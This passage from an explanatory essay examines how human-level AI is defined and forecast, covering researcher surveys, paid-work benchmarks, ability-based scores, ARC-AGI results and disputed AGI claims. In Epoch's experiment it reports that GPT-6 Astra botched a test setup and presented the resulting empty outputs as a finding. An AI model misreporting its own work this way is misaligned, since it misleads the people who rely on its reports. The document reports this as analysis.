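- Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the FAOL question, they had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
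- They may have included physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, although the question said otherwise.

Disruption to science probably explains little of the gap. Even the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037, and a disaster would have had to seem very likely and very close to cause a difference that large.

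The physical-work explanation also doesn't fit the forecasts for AI research. In the first survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, respondents put HLMI 45 years away, but those who answered about occupations put the full automation of AI research 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. AI researchers do almost no physical work, so something else must have made their job seem harder to automate than "every task". In 2023, too, the jobs people named as likely to be among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics.

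Misreading is more plausible. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of forecasting methods, describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which survey respondents were told to disregard. If researchers can make this mistake while writing a review, some respondents probably made it while hurrying through a 16-minute survey.

Respondents also gave dates for individual tasks that conflict with the HLMI date. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, three years after the HLMI date. But a machine that can do every task can do that one too, so HLMI can't come first. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent even though the averages are not.

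### How the dates changed

Grace and her co-workers asked about HLMI and FAOL in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical wording. Grace and colleagues give these dates:

| Milestone | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

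The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but respondents from the two original conferences gave very similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of researchers.

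The forecast dates for specific tasks barely moved over the same period, shifting by an average of one year across the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is partly because respondents already expected AI to do most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates couldn't become much earlier. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds about the distant goal much more than about the steps towards it.

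Changing the definition has had a less predictable effect. Müller and Bostrom used an easier target than the 2016 survey and, as expected, got an earlier typical date, between 2040 and 2050 rather than 2061. But Zhang and colleagues also used an easier target than HLMI, and their respondents gave 2060. Researchers may respond more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact percentage of tasks in the question.

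Forecasts for some of the tasks can now be checked against what happened. Each forecast below is the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of AI doing the task. The outcomes are approximate because few of the milestones had an official test.

| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | About 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by then |
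| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by then in this form |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2016 | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

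The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player games in 2019, though it didn't enter the tournament. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft 2 players in the same year, but it wasn't better than the best players and didn't play from video alone.

The largest errors are in mathematics. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the work, while the survey asked for a solution without further human input. But the month before, OpenAI had posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz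 writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the attempts began from a single prompt.

Respondents were therefore too pessimistic about writing, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about laundry. Only a few dozen people answered each question in 2016, and seven milestones are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. But the results do show that researchers misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, since in 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before winning the Putnam.

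*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people choose that gap in every decade, their dates are little evidence of how close the technology is. The 2023 survey's HLMI date, 24 years away, falls in the same range. It may still be right, but we would expect a date like that whether or not the respondents had good evidence.

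In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

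These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Combining the median expert's answers gives a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. The question also concerns when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

### Tests on paid work

Several groups now test how much paid work current AI systems can do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture and product design. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use a computer to carry out a task, gets the same instructions and files the freelancer got. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the failed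 work was below a professional standard, and much of the rest was incomplete or unusable.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress on something close to Nilsson's fraction, though the index counts projects rather than jobs. It excludes all physical work and any work that needs a team or regular contact with a client. Even on this favourable selection, the best system falls short of the "most" in OpenAI's definition.

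METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It has human experts complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

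ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × ln(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. A horizon of twelve hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert twelve hours. The model may finish much faster, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

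According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR judged that companies' unreleased models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR also measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos that month, at 3.1 hours for 80% success. The institute's experts had just predicted that the best result by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours.

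Employers usually need more than 80% reliability. Extending the fitted curve for the public models suggests that they would reach 95% success only on tasks that take an expert about nine minutes or less. The curve is a weak guide this far from its middle, but the estimate shows how strongly the horizon depends on the reliability required.

The longest horizons also rest on limited evidence. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Metavert reports that, on those long tasks, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that METR may skip some models or measure them well after release, so its figures can lag behind the newest systems.

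In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

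They count 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A person who checked only whether the report was complete and well written could easily have missed the error.

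Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre, so the result depended on which people Epoch compared the models with.

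These averages understate progress in one respect, because they leave out a mastered task that would raise the score under Nilsson's test. Before the October test, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

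## Having the full range of human abilities

When an AI system fails at a paid project, the failure doesn't show whether it misread an image, lost track of an instruction or reasoned badly. Another way to define human-level AI is to list the abilities people have and test a machine on each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper means one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them, and doesn't offer the definition as a guide to which jobs machines will take over.

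### Ten abilities from psychology

Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which nearly all major intelligence tests now follow. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many different tests and analysed which scores rose and fell together. For instance, people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, so the theory attributes both to one broad ability.

The theory has three levels. The top level is general intelligence, which is included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The middle level consists of broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom level consists of more than 80 narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement.

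Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and touch, to measure the mind rather than the body, and sorted the other abilities into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They divide each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. In the domain of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, working out what other people know or believe two, planning one, and adapting to an unstated rule one. They describe kinds of task instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system by trying such tasks on it, so two graders may reach different totals.

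| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
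| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning accounted for 17 of those points, and sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, accounted for another ten. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but lost all four points for accuracy because they often made things up.

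Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so information from one conversation is unavailable in the next unless other software supplies it again. Developers work around this by putting long documents into the model's input or attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. Long inputs take a lot of computation, and they don't suit work that builds up over days or weeks.

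Newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their original scores. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that year that a score of 100% was unlikely within twelve months. Without newer scores, nobody can say how much of the gap has closed.

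### Averages that hide a missing ability

Adding up points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and would then function like a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

An invented example with four abilities shows the problem. One system scores 60 in each. The other scores 80 in three of them and 0 in memory. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by four, is 60 for both. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

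even system: (60 × 60 × 60 × 60)^(1/4) = 60

uneven system: (80 × 80 × 80 × 0)^(1/4) = 0

The geometric mean ranks the even system first, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the uneven system's memory score rose from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean would rise by a quarter of a point, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 27.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these and other averages in one measure. They all belong to a single family:

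M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here the *s*'s are the scores, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more, when *p* is −1. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is the same as dividing the area under its curve by the width of that range.

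| Invented system | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven | 80, 80, 80, 0 | 60 | 0 | about 20 |

GPT-4 gets a coherence-based score of 7% across the ten domains, and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati prefers these lower figures because abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole.

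When *p* is negative, a score of zero makes the formula divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve that figure. The coherence-based score is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% if the zero were kept.

A more serious problem is that the score depends on how the list divides mental abilities. The older version of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on that ability, and none of its scores would have been zero. Its coherence-based score would then be about 54% instead of 24% for the same model, while the arithmetic mean would change only from 57% to 61%. Fourati's measure is therefore useful for detecting a missing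 ability, but it is a poor guide to how far a system is from human level.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
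- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties here, but attention and metacognition are, though neither had its own domain in the earlier list. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of intelligence. The DeepMind researchers would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

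The two proposals differ more in how they compare AI with people. Hendrycks and colleagues give no human scores to compare with GPT-5's 57%. Many well-educated adults would probably fall short of 100%, which requires mastery of everything tested. The DeepMind researchers want to test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school on the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. They would then report the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, with no overall score.

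The DeepMind researchers also want to test a whole system, including any tools built into it. A chatbot that looks up its own notes from last week might get credit for memory that Hendrycks and colleagues would not give it. Testing the model alone ignores how people use it, but as the DeepMind researchers admit, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet.

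The paper describes a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in every one. The faculties are related, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fail. A machine that is average in each ability is therefore more well-rounded than a typical person.

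The framework came without results for any real system, partly because good tests didn't exist. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties, out of ten, where the gaps in testing were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which a computer could check every step. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasted this kind of achievement with the mistakes that leading models still make on simple questions. One of its questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

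The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants, such as versions with different names or a different layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses and doesn't represent everyday use. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of Anthropic's models on the exam, fell from 93% to 74%.

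Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a single mistake in a group of 16 questions counts as failure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get through a whole group only 61% of the time. The real figures are better because the errors cluster. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

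The exam doesn't show that these models are less reliable than people. Four people each tried the original question in every group, without a calculator or other tools, and 91% of their answers were right, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody tested whether the same people would succeed 16 times in a row.

People and the models differed most clearly in which kinds of questions they got wrong. People did worst on questions about calculation and manipulating symbols, with 76% correct, and best on questions about images, with 84%. The models did the reverse, scoring 98% on calculation and symbols and 83% on images. (The human figures include questions that the researchers later dropped, so only the ranking of question types is comparable.) Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. It raised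 the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on calculation and symbols but by only three on images.

Abilities go together in people, so an employer can safely assume that a professional mathematician can count mugs. The same inference fails for a machine, which is a good reason to test every ability separately. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll list should also be used with care, because psychologists based its groupings on patterns in human scores that machines don't share. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls it an open question whether tests adapted from human psychology measure the same thing in machines as in people.

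The contrast also weakens Fourati's argument about the weakest part. Claude's poor visual perception didn't stop it from helping to prove a theorem, because the work didn't require vision. A missing ability limits a system only on tasks that need it, although a great many jobs probably need long-term memory.

### Objections to a human yardstick

One objection is that "human" doesn't set a definite standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

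Majumdar is right about the phrase on its own. But once the people, tasks and tools are specified, as the DeepMind researchers propose, the comparison has a definite answer. It is still a sociological comparison, but that is not a defect in a forecast, because forecasters need a target that others can recognise when a machine reaches it. Majumdar's broader claim, that a system is general only relative to a chosen set of tasks, is harder to rebut. Even a careful definition contains choices that need defending. For example, GPT-5's coherence-based score more than doubles when two kinds of memory are combined into one.

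A second objection is that people aren't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival and that we don't notice what we can't do. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen at chess, and he seems brilliant only because other people are so bad at it. In their view, a definition based on a well-educated adult contradicts itself by calling a specialised creature general. It also sets too narrow a goal, because many valuable tasks are beyond any person.

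Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, answered that no person has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems in a lifetime.

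Their answer is convincing as far as it goes. An ability that would take a million years to acquire is useless, and we wouldn't credit a machine with it either. But the objection is to the word "general", and "human-level" doesn't depend on that word, because a machine could match people across all ten domains whether or not people count as general.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This example shows that a certain set of abilities, combined in one system, is enough to learn a trade, run a household and do science. No other list of abilities has that kind of support. But the human example doesn't show that every ability on the list is necessary. The DeepMind researchers themselves expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines, and they note that machines already have some abilities that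 people lack, such as measuring distance with lasers.

A definition that requires every human ability is met only when the slowest ability to develop reaches human level. A forecast based on it would therefore depend on how fast long-term memory and vision are improving, and rapid progress in mathematics would hardly affect the date. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the list of abilities and judge a machine by how quickly it learns unfamiliar tasks.

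## Learning new tasks as efficiently as people

The case for judging machines by how they learn comes largely from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people the two go together, since nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays it well must be good at learning. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 because engineers had built it for chess, and it could do little else.

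### Buying skill with data

Chollet points out that developers can make a system more skilled at a task by writing knowledge of the task into it or by giving it more data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be helpless in a situation unlike any it had stored.

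OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's formula therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. In words, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a high level of skill at tasks that demand a lot of generalisation, from little prior knowledge and little experience. In symbols:

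I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G ÷ (P + E)]

- ω is the value we place on the task, and θ is the level of skill required.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ covers all such courses.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training, also as a share of the solution.
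- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that it must still work out, beyond its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training examples.

Chollet measures these shares by the length of the shortest computer program that would supply them. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two hypothetical systems both learn to solve it. The first starts with 100 relevant bits, gets 400 from practice and works out the other 500, so G ÷ (P + E) is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second also starts with 100 bits but gets 800 from practice and works out only 100, so its result is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. The extra data lowers the second system's result in two ways, by increasing the experience it used and by reducing what it had to work out.

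Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula is mainly a guide to designing tests, and Chollet doesn't present it as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning. By Chollet's definition, a brilliant doctor who lost the ability to learn anything new would have skill but no intelligence, though most people would still call her intelligent.

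### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published his definition with a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20%.

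ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The best score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that some of the progress on both versions came from developers training models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it explains that a developer could have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code numbers for colours while solving a puzzle, although its instructions didn't mention them.

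ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, which introduce new rules or combine earlier ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 private games that differ from the 25 public ones and are harder. It scores each level by the number of actions:

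level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. The best model at launch scored 0.5%.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human figure in the formula is roughly the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester would score 48%.

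### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called a provider adapter. A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

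In a run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Keeping its reasoning mattered far more than how much it reasoned. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort.

Newer models also do much better when they can keep their reasoning. Faisal gives the December scores:

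| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

OpenAI had complained in July about the standard harness, which made its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every move. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up without any company's special settings makes the comparison fair.

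That is a good reason to compare models on the standard harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

The adapter score is more informative for comparing a model with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and it would be odd to deny the model the same ability. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. Some other harnesses do depend on the game, including one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness too. But an employer who uses Astra can also use the memory features, so it makes sense to count them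 as part of the system.

Neither score fully measures intelligence in Chollet's sense. Counting actions measures the experience a system gains inside a game, but his formula also includes what the system knew beforehand. If Astra practised on thousands of similar games during training, it needed less experience with each new one. The private games reduce this concern because they are meant to be unlike anything public, but they can't rule out such practice. The result does show that Astra, once trained, learns unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than people.

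The 99.9% run cost far more per game than a human tester. It cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Models also learn these games in some of the ways people do. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and compared what they said with the written reasoning of several AI agents. Both people and agents tested hypotheses and drew analogies. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent compared a puzzle to peg solitaire. People explored without a definite idea in mind more often than agents did. They also described rules loosely in 50% of their successful games, compared with 14.3% for the agents, which sometimes recorded exact coordinates. Part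 of that gap may come from comparing speech with writing, since people talking during a game have little reason to be precise.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

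ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency, but ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI" because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he called the model impressive and said the key question was how robustly it would model new environments.

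Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports criticism of the claim from two Australian academics. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that ARC-AGI-3 tests only one part of intelligence, and that he was confident Astra would fail at some trivial thing an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by. She also objected to OpenAI's charter using economic value as the threshold for general intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

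Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could check Walsh's prediction by giving Astra and a group of eight-year-olds the same tasks, and they could answer Marcus's question by testing Astra on messier problems. Which system produced a given result is also a factual question. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, so it isn't evidence about Astra. Even the charter's definition can be partly checked against facts, since GPT-6 Astra's 21% on the Remote Labor Index is far from "most" work.

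No amount of testing would settle other disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He thinks the first large language models qualified because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Walsh expects AGI to match all human mental abilities. The two could agree about all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Brockman's claim is harder to classify because, until he says what he means by AGI, nobody can tell which facts would prove him wrong.

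### What a child and a language model learn from

Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. He said it would read far less than people do and learn better from it. That would exceed human efficiency, but current models are far less efficient than people at learning language.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 150,000 times as many as the child heard.

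Children also learn from what they see. If each of the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries ten bits per second, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day receives about 4 × 10^15 bits of raw visual data over ten years, roughly eight times as much as the text Meta used. Most of this data is repetitive, however, and Chollet's formula counts only information that is new and relevant to the task. Children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words.

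Another possible explanation is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Chollet accepts that people are born with useful assumptions about the world, but he argues that evolution passes information into the genes very slowly and that we share most of this innate knowledge with other animals. If he is right, our innate knowledge must contain far less information than a library of text.

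Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, but a trained model can learn a new game in fewer moves than an adult. Which learner seems more efficient depends on whether we count the learning each did before the task began.

### A ten-year-old and a model play Pokémon

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the chance at about 80% that an AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of comparable difficulty before the end of the year. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which she thought was not far from the time a ten-year-old would need (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

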